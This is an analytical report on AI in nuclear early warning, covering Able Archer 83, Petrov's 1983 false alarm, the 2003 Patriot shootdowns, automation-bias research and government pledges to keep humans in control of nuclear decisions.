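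In March 1984 the KGB's London chief had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The office had taken the story from a British newspaper, and it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked as strategically important. KGB practice was to leave out the specific source, so a reader in Moscow who had also seen the newspaper could easily have counted one article as two independent reports.

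### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it used new procedures and message formats, and the forces in the scenario moved through successive alert stages instead of starting at the highest. Some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads. The Board dates the exercise to 7–11 November, while a British report gives 2–11 November. Jones and colleagues treat it as part of a larger series of exercises, for which 19,000 American soldiers had already flown to Europe.

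Moscow sent a telegram on 8 or 9 November ordering KGB offices in Western Europe to report on the increased alert at American bases. The order presupposed this increase, so an officer who saw nothing unusual would have had to contradict headquarters. The Soviet armed forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would deliver them.

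American indicators failed in the opposite direction. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force general whose instinct had been to leave American readiness unchanged, described the failure in a 1989 memorandum printed in a State Department *Editorial Note*. On 5 November he read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert for three days. If the order applied equally to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to fly within 30 minutes. But the formal warning system showed nothing, because each sign had an innocent explanation. The flights stopped after dark, and two quiet days, a weekend and a Soviet national holiday followed. Analysts did not raise a warning until about 9 November, after photographs showed fully armed fighters at one base.

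According to a second report, Soviet air units in Poland were preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons as part of their alert. Perroots did not receive this report until December. He found the two reports together much more ominous and wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known about the second one earlier. More accurate information could therefore have led him to raise the American alert, which Soviet observers might have mistaken for the start of an attack.

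The formal American assessments of 1984 dismissed Soviet fear as propaganda. The Board objected less to that conclusion than to its certainty. It wanted analysts to estimate how likely each plausible explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts thought propaganda three times as likely as real fear, but thought ignoring real fear would do 100 times as much harm as taking propaganda seriously. Commanders should then plan their exercises as if the fear might be real.

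### How close was the danger?

The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviet Union, but admitted that it was hard to tell how much. American intelligence agencies had seen no large-scale preparations for war, although the Board questioned whether the agencies would have detected any. Jones and colleagues call the Board's review the strongest evidence that the danger was real. A CIA (1997) historical study also judged that genuine fear was "closer to the truth" than disinformation as an explanation of the war scare.

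The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. An article in War on the Rocks makes the fair point that the best evidence of what Soviet leaders believed must come from the Eastern bloc rather than from American intelligence. It cites intelligence files and interviews with senior Soviet officials that do not support the story of a near-catastrophe.

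Some of these claims are compatible, because the KGB could send urgent collection orders years before it had a working system to analyse the replies. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains 233 pages of East German records showing that the KGB and the Stasi were developing RYAN together between 1981 and 1989. If RYAN was still unfinished in 1983, it probably did not direct the military alert.

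The evidence that some Soviet air units went on alert is strong, because American intercepts recorded it. There is much less evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week, or came close to launching one. The defector Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London, supplied much of what the West knew about RYAN. He knew nothing of the military alert and thought the programme might be an internal political ploy. CIA analysts who responded to Perroots thought Andropov might have encouraged fear of the West to win military support. In another report, released by the National Security Archive, the CIA conceded that it did not know how far the scare reflected real fear. The Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had removed the Perroots memorandum and related records from its official history.

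According to a Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, also released by the Archive, NATO's exercises had become so realistic that they were hard to tell apart from preparations for a large attack.

### More information and more confidence

Better collection might not have solved the problem on either side. In his book chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), Richards Heuer, who wrote about the psychology of analysis for the CIA, questions the assumption that analysts go wrong mainly because they lack information. His best-known evidence is a betting experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1973.

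Slovic recruited eight experienced handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. He showed them 88 variables from a typical record of past performance, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse's last race. According to *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012), which reproduces Heuer's account, each handicapper picked the 5 variables he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if he could have more. The handicappers predicted a series of races with each of these four amounts of information and said how confident they were.

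As a group, they were no more accurate with 40 variables than with five. As they received more variables, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. But all eight became more confident with each addition. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy only when they had five variables, as Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020) points out.

The experiment had only eight participants, and its design made the extra data less useful than the first five items, because each handicapper had already chosen what he valued most. It therefore does not show that an important missing report would be useless. Handicappers also learn the result of every race, whereas warning analysts may never learn whether an attack was being considered. Without that feedback to correct it, overconfidence could be worse among the analysts.

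### What AI adds to the search for signs

An image-recognition model trained on labelled examples can search satellite pictures for missile launchers. Suppose the pictures show ten launchers among 100,000 other vehicles, and the model finds 90% of the launchers and mistakes one other vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. It will flag nine launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Only about 8% of the flagged vehicles are launchers, but an analyst can now check 109 vehicles instead of 100,010. The model is therefore very valuable for deciding where people should look, but treating every flagged vehicle as a launcher would give a badly wrong count.

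Automation can also change the meaning of an indicator. Suppose analysts previously had time to examine a tenth of the pictures and saw launchers away from their bases three times a month. A model that examined every picture would find about 30 cases a month even if the other country had changed nothing. Analysts would need to run the model on old pictures before they could tell whether activity had risen.

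Models can also look for changes in routine. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 32 specialists, describes how software can learn the "patterns of life" of an organisation, including one that runs nuclear weapons, using data from sensors and people's phones. But the software may detect an unusual pattern without showing its cause, or miss activity hidden by a normal routine. If a model had learned that Soviet flying stopped around the November holiday, it might have treated the 1983 suspension as routine, as people did.

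Language models can summarise more reports than a person could read. They are probably most useful for finding material that an analyst then opens and checks. Relying on a summary is riskier, because it can drop the word "possibly" or merge two accounts that disagree. Shaw and colleagues also note that the models sometimes invent plausible falsehoods. In an indicator system, one invented sign would triple the odds in the example above, and a reader who saw only the summary could not correct the error.

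### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in the town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. The US military used AI during the war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets much more quickly. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

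The military's general use of AI does not prove that a model selected the school. An out-of-date record could have been enough to cause such a strike. A person using a target list that still described a building as military could make the same mistake as a model, although a faster process would leave less time to check the record against a recent picture. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to know when someone last reviewed the target's entry and what, if anything, the software recommended.

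Outdated data could also cause errors in nuclear warning. A model that compares today's activity with a list of missile bases will misclassify a site whose use has changed since the list was made, and its score may not show that the list is old.

### Acting before a launch

Some US officials want warning early enough to stop missiles before they are launched. This approach is called "left of launch" because events before the launch appear to its left on a timeline. The methods range from cyberattacks and sabotage to air strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI is now bringing this approach to nuclear weapons.

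The article quotes a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, which recommended "left-of-launch" methods as a cheaper and more sustainable part of missile defence. The quoted passage does not mention AI. A US missile defence review five years later went further and counted attacks on an enemy's missiles, as well as interceptors, as part of defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability. The article also reports a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus Power for an AI system to support strategic decisions.

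These documents show an interest in acting before launch and a purchase of AI for strategic analysis. The New Republic infers that the two are connected, partly from a trade report that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The connection is plausible, but tracking launches is an ordinary intelligence task, and the article does not show that US commanders would order a strike on the software's advice.

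Rhombus's results are also hard to interpret. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate, leaving an average of about 19 wrong predictions a day. The percentage means little unless we know what the software was predicting. If a country launched missiles on 20 days a year, someone who predicted "no launch" every day would be right 95% of the time but would never warn of a launch.

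The company also says that it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases only looked like nuclear preparation. Outsiders cannot check this claim. If it is true, it supports the intermediate view, in which AI is used to look for reasons to doubt an alarm.

Striking before the other side launches requires much stronger evidence from indicators than raising readiness does, because a strike on another country's nuclear missiles would be very hard to undo. Indicators can seldom provide close to the 99% certainty required in the earlier launch example. Suppose the chance that a country is preparing an attack this month is 1 in 10,000, and that five more signs appear than analysts expected, each of which triples the odds. The chance rises only to about 2%. A policy of striking early could also make the indicators less reliable, because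 a country that feared such a strike would disperse its missiles sooner, and dispersal is one of the signs the other side looks for.

### Forged evidence and repeated reports

An opponent, or a third country that wanted to start a war, could fabricate signs that an attack was being prepared. A forged recording might seem to show a general ordering missiles out of their bases, and a forged picture might seem to show them leaving. Shaw and colleagues add that AI can help a deceiver send each of thousands of people a different message, through private channels that nobody else monitors.

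The possibility of undetected forgery would weaken genuine evidence even if nobody forged anything. Suppose a leaked picture of missiles leaving their base is certain to appear before an attack and has a 2% chance of appearing when no attack is coming. Seeing the picture should then multiply the estimated odds of an attack by 50. If there is also a 10% chance that someone would forge such a picture when no attack was coming, the factor falls to about eight. Leaders might therefore dismiss a real picture, especially if they hoped it was false.

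The best way to check a picture is to compare it with an observation that the forger could not also have forged, such as one from the analysts' own satellite. Several articles or messages showing the same picture do not help, because they all rely on that picture, but a language model's summary may describe them as "multiple sources" that agree. Tracing each report to its origin would reduce this problem, but it requires a record of where the report came from, which the Greenham Common cable did not include.

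### What a fair test would measure

Simulated nuclear crises, in which language models play national leaders, mostly test what a model chooses to do. The designers have usually decided the facts in advance, so a model's choice to escalate or show caution is weak evidence of how well it interprets intelligence. A test of early warning would give models the reports that analysts had on a particular day and ask for the probability of an attack.

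Able Archer would make a good test case, but history books in a model's training data would reveal how it ended. The testers would have to disguise the names and dates or use files that have never been public. They would also need to include many quiet months, so that a model that always raised the alarm would not score well. Finally, they could give the model 5 reports, then 10, 20 and 40, the same steps Slovic used, and check whether its stated confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

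## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Most proposals for AI in early warning count on a person to reject its errors. The best-known evidence that people can do this comes from a Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer in 1983. But in 2003, American missile crews trusted their computers and shot down two allied aircraft. In most laboratory experiments, people have also tended to accept the machine's errors, although the participants were not warning crews.

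### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system, called Oko, had formally entered service only the previous December. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven working satellites at the time.

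The satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so infrared light from the ground had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs it. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun happened to be almost in line that night. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, with little air above them to absorb it. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the finding of the Soviet investigation, which reportedly blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting.

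The computer first reported one launch. A few minutes later it reported more, five in all, and raised the alarm to "missile attack". Forden and his co-authors think different clouds reflected sunlight in turn. The alarm went automatically to the next command post, and apparently on to the General Staff, so Petrov could not have held it back. He could only tell his superiors whether to believe it.

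Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Operators also saw no launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Petrov then reported that the alarm was false, without knowing what had gone wrong. Forden and his co-authors write that he "took no action", but his report was an action.

Podvig lists three other reasons for Petrov's doubt. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, so it was only a partly independent check, but these three reasons did not depend on that night's data.

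Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites. A clear radar screen in the first 15 minutes would therefore have been no evidence against an attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars stayed clear even when missiles should have appeared. That would have settled the matter, but only after Petrov had to report. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that "satellite radar operators" had registered no missiles. He probably meant the people who watched the satellite picture, because the Oko satellites detected missiles by their heat, not by radar.

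### What Petrov's superiors might have done

Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would not have launched on a satellite warning alone. The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes that it would have. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that would carry the order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

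At least three command posts stood between Petrov's bunker and the political leaders. Podvig found no evidence that any of these posts was ready to treat the alarm as real or that the General Staff considered acting on it. He thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov.

Chatham House, a research institute in London, gives Petrov more credit, because his report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. Podvig's account is compatible with this. He writes that the threshold for that command was "not prohibitively high", and sending it would have removed one of the main safeguards against a launch. He also accepts that the Soviet Union had the technical means to launch on warning, and Blair believed it had prepared to do so. Petrov seems to have reduced the chance of a dangerous step, though a launch would still have required several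 more.

### How much one success can prove

The 1983 alarm shows that an officer can reject a computer's warning under severe pressure, but it is very little evidence of how often officers would do so. Even if officers rejected only 5% of false alarms, there would be a 5% chance that they would reject the first one.

In another Soviet case, on 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing his equipment to a visiting Communist Party official. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and it reported a missile attack from China to every higher command post, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, according to Podvig, the system was using the trajectory of an American missile for calibration and treated it as a real one.

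Including the 1983 alarm and the six American threat assessment conferences of 1977–83, there were nine serious false alarms in seven years, and people rejected all nine. If the nine were independent and typical, this record would rule out a rejection rate below about 72% at 95% confidence.

The nine false alarms were probably easier to judge than typical alarms in a crisis, because nobody was expecting an attack at the time and staff could often check a sensor that showed nothing. A person who called every alarm false would also have been right all nine times.

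Petrov's reasons may not help the next officer either. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but that would be a bad rule if an enemy did begin with a small strike. He was also sensible to distrust a new and faulty system, but an officer with a much better system would have less reason to doubt it.

### Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks and can fire interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

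The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and judged that it was heading straight for the battery. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria were far too broad. They covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a descending aircraft could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

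Several other checks had failed. The Tornado should have answered an electronic challenge with a coded reply, but its transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

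The crew had about one minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, they might have died because they waited.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and the Tornado might well have survived this failure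 if the criteria had been tighter or the crew had hesitated.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this safeguard failed. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, found an F/A-18 instead and destroyed it. The officer could have stopped the system, but either did not know or had forgotten which mode it was in.

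The figures also show why trust in the system seemed reasonable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights in 30 days and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a very low rate, but they were two of only eleven engagements, so about 18% of Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Board thought a largely automatic system was well suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

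These cases don't give a failure rate, because inquiries examine the crews that fired and there seems to be no published count of the false tracks that Patriot crews rejected. Unlike a nuclear warning crew, a Patriot crew also controls a weapon and may be the target. Petrov had more time, no weapon, and several levels of command above him.

### Experiments with automated aids

Experiments can measure how often people miss a machine's errors, because the experimenter decides when the machine is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced important events. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

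The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of them, whereas students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Warning crews are trained professionals who can telephone a sensor site, so they may well do better than students. But the students' task was easier in one way, because they could always find the truth by reading a gauge, while a warning crew has no instrument that is always right.

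### Rare targets

A person checking what a filter has discarded has a different problem, because almost none of it matters. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. The miss rate rose steeply as the tools became rarer.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
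|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When people seldom find anything, they stop looking sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that this effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Warning crews can also look again, and a moving missile is easier to notice than a tool in a still picture. But nuclear attacks are much rarer than one in a hundred. The result applies best to analysts who audit rejected tracks and least to an officer who has just heard an alarm.

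### Advice from AI, and teams of people and AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

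A short introduction to AI might therefore make an officer trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. The experiment does not establish this, because the experimenters measured people's existing knowledge of AI and did not vary it. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, whereas a warning officer knows the equipment and could help start a war.

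*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI alone was better.

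A likely reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can tell when to ignore it, while people who are worse overrule it at the wrong moments. For nuclear warning, nobody can measure whether people or AI are better at recognising a real attack. The experiments mostly used civilian tasks with frequent cases and known answers, and they appeared before mid-2023, so today's models could well change which tasks people do better than AI. The result still suggests that a reviewer is most valuable when they know something the software doesn't, as Petrov did.

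Far fewer published experiments have tested serving officers or intelligence analysts, and none appears to have examined how a nuclear warning crew handles an AI system's errors. In 2025 Shanahan warned that automation bias is especially dangerous when time is short, evidence is ambiguous and stress is extreme. Those conditions fit a missile alarm well, but he was arguing from general knowledge. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop that year agreed that more psychological research was needed on how people react to the way information is framed and presented, with or without AI.

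### What a reviewer's error rate would mean

Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year. If its reviewers reject 99% of false alarms, one will get past them every 100 years on average. If they reject only 60%, one will get past them every two and a half years, which is 40 times as often.

More levels of review help only if the people at each level judge the alarm independently. Four command posts that each independently rejected 60% of false alarms would let one through about every 39 years. If the later posts accepted the first one's judgement, one would get through every two and a half years.

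Improving the machine can let more false alarms get past reviewers if they come to trust it too much. Suppose engineers cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, but reviewers then reject only 60% of them instead of 99%. A false alarm would get past the reviewers every 25 years on average, instead of every 100. Hawley describes something similar in the US Army, which came to trust the Patriot's automatic mode after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and reduced its crews' training and experience.

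### Do the proposed remedies work?

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), a study of only 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience an automated aid's failures while training for a simulated process-control task. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although not always thoroughly enough. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice, but did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. They also found that two people working together made as many errors as one working alone.

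The Army's experience is similar. After 2003 it added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considers this a real improvement. But the courses barely got longer, soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job, and the same kinds of mistake recurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley draws on long experience and reports no controlled comparison.

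Frequent drills with false alarms would give nuclear warning crews practice they cannot get from real events. But drill data can reach live screens, as it did in January 1978 and November 1979, so drills should run on equipment with no connection to the live system.

Someone who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's has to look at the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of making people think before they accepted advice. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, with no deadline like that of a missile attack.

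If the alarm itself is the machine's verdict, the officer who receives it cannot judge the evidence before seeing that verdict, but someone else can. For example, a radar operator could report what the radar shows before hearing that a satellite has detected a launch. This would take no extra time if operators reported continuously, and it would keep the radar report independent of the satellite report.

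**Showing uncertainty.** A confidence score is meant to help people know when to be careful. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that scores in AI-assisted decisions helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right. The final decisions were no more accurate, probably because people knew little that the model did not. In nuclear warning, there are no real attacks to calibrate the score against, so it could also be high when the system is wrong, which might do more harm than showing no score.

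*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence scores clearly affected how well people and AI performed together.

Explanations that an officer can check are more promising. If the system had told Petrov that all five launches came from one satellite that was looking towards the sun, he would have had something to test. Telling him that the heat signature resembled a missile would only have restated the alarm. Most experiments on explanations have not used statements that a second source could confirm within a minute or two, so their disappointing results may not apply to explanations like the first one.

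None of these methods will work if commanders punish people for using them, as in Blair's account of the crews dismissed for cancelling alarms too slowly. Petrov faced an investigation too, and Forden and colleagues write that he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for faults in a system the authorities had rushed into service.

### Dismissing a real alarm

The opposite error is to dismiss a correct alarm because so many earlier ones were false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a task and interrupted it with alarms. The alarms were genuine 25% of the time for some students, and 50% or 75% for others. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, so those with 25% genuine alarms responded to roughly a quarter of them. In the first section's peacetime example, only 0.1% of alarms are real. Someone who matched that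 rate, and could not tell real alarms from false ones, would ignore 999 real attacks in 1,000.

Professionals can do much better. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 alerts that warned American controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded to them late. The controllers could usually see the aircraft on their own displays and had often acted before the alert sounded. Missile warning crews rarely have such a view of events before the alarm.

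In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command posts of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. About thirty posts received it, and Podvig reports that only one obeyed. Officers at the others correctly recognised an error. Their judgement was excellent if they noticed something odd about that particular message, but if they distrusted automatic orders in general, they might have ignored a genuine one as well. Podvig also thinks that the poor reputation of Soviet warning equipment helped to prevent disaster because operators were quick to suspect a malfunction, though the same suspicion would have delayed their response to a real attack.

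Institutions can overcorrect too. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

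## Which judgements stay with people, and does faster analysis give them more time?

People catch a machine's mistakes more easily at some points in the warning chain than at others. There are roughly seven steps between detecting a flash of heat and ordering a launch, and software already does most of the work in the first three. The table follows the American system because more is publicly known about it than about any other.

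| Step | Who or what does it now | What AI could take over | What a person can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software with thresholds that engineers set | Rejecting clutter with a learned filter | Whether the sensor works, but rarely what the filter discarded |
| Tracking | Rule-based software, with operators validating the result | Linking detections when many objects fly close together | Whether another sensor has a matching track |
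| Classification | Software that compares the event with recorded launches, plus an operator | Scoring how closely the object resembles each known type | The raw signal, announced launches and known exercises |
| Attack assessment | NORAD's commander and staff | Combining the data and searching for innocent explanations | Which sensors reported, and whether an attack makes political sense |
| Statement of confidence | NORAD's commander | Supplying a numerical score | The reasons for the score and the base rate behind it |
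| Presentation of options | Senior officers, using plans prepared in advance | Ranking options or drafting new ones | Little, unless someone asks what the software left out |
| Decision to launch | The president | Nothing, under stated US policy | All of the above, in a few minutes |

Human checks are weakest at the detection stage, because an officer can telephone a radar site about a track on the display but won't know to ask about one that a filter removed.

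Presenting options is the step where AI could most directly influence a president without breaking a promise to leave launch decisions to people. In the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, Austin Long describes how this could happen gradually. American presidents have a binder of reference material, known as the Black Book, for urgent nuclear decisions. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. Later the software might guess what the president wanted to know, and eventually recommend courses of action with arguments for and against. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the last.

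The launch decision can be divided. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that a president might approve one overall option, and autonomous weapons already near their targets could then strike without further approval. No US nuclear delivery system can do this now, and he was looking roughly 30 years ahead. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire thought that only the first decision to use nuclear weapons clearly requires a person, because leaders would delegate many later decisions.

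### What governments have promised

The best-known commitment is a sentence that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024 and that each government included in its own account of their meeting. Vaddi called that a win by the standards of US–Chinese arms control, but added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." The table compares the sentence, as quoted in Saalman's February 2026 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), with other commitments.

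| Commitment | Key wording | Force | Does it cover warning data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | No |
| US nuclear policy review, 2022 | A person "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | National policy | In principle |
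| Britain and France, 2022 | Their own versions of the US promise | Political commitment | In principle |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in an enacted law | Not directly |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | National policy | No |

The American promise is the broadest, because it covers "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. Britain and France used similar language in a joint paper with the United States in 2022. Read literally, the promise would require a person even at the detection step, where software already discards signals that nobody reviews. More plausibly, it means that a person must validate the attack assessment, but the review does not define what that person must see or be able to check.

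The drafting history suggests that nobody settled this question. McGuire recalled that when he proposed in 2021 to rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea odd. He thought the sentence ruling it out got into the review partly because officials had more pressing concerns.

It is also uncertain whether the promise still stands. The Trump administration issued no nuclear policy review in 2025, although Strategic Command repeated the wording to Congress that March. Saalman found no sign that anyone had explicitly withdrawn the promise.

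American law adds little on warning. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the full sentence. But Congress titled the section a "sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Such a title usually marks an opinion rather than an enforceable duty, and the sentence uses "should" where a binding rule would use "shall". Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

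Stricter proposals have not become law. In 2023, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to forbid spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control". Those bills also covered the launch but not the warning. In June 2026, Senator Gillibrand introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), on the Defense Department's secure and accountable use of AI. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

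Russia has not published a promise like the American one. However, Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop. Her European Leadership Network study drew on national literature reviews and confidential discussions among experts from the five countries. She could not tell how far the five countries' interpretations of this idea overlapped. Agreement in such discussions is also weaker evidence of policy than a public commitment.

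The United Nations General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI, including one in late 2025 on AI in nuclear command systems. These resolutions are recommendations, so they do not bind the nuclear-armed states. The 2024 Blueprint for Action, which came out of an international summit on military AI, also emphasises human control over nuclear use, but it does not bind them either. Sixty-three countries endorsed it, but China and India did not.

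### China, India and the United States compared

Saalman compared the three countries' official documents on nuclear posture and AI, then used technical, media and industry reports to identify systems that might contain AI. The United States publishes by far the most, followed by China.

China's wording on human control has become less specific. Its 2024 statement with the United States referred to nuclear weapons, but its arms control white paper a year later went back to "relevant weapons systems", a phrase China had used at the United Nations in 2021. China has not renounced the 2024 statement, and the broader phrase may well include nuclear weapons. But China has never publicly defined "human control", so outsiders cannot tell whether a person must examine the warning or only approve the launch.

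This uncertainty matters more because China's chain of command may be short. According to a study that Saalman cites, launch orders would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, to the missile units. Warning data would instead go to joint regional command posts for analysis and distribution. A commitment that covered only the Commission's decision would leave out the posts that decide what the Commission sees.

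Under rules India published in 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, but the government has officially said almost nothing about AI in nuclear systems. India's 2022 official report on AI in defence does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian officials refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. Retired officers and academics have called for human oversight, but they cannot commit the government.

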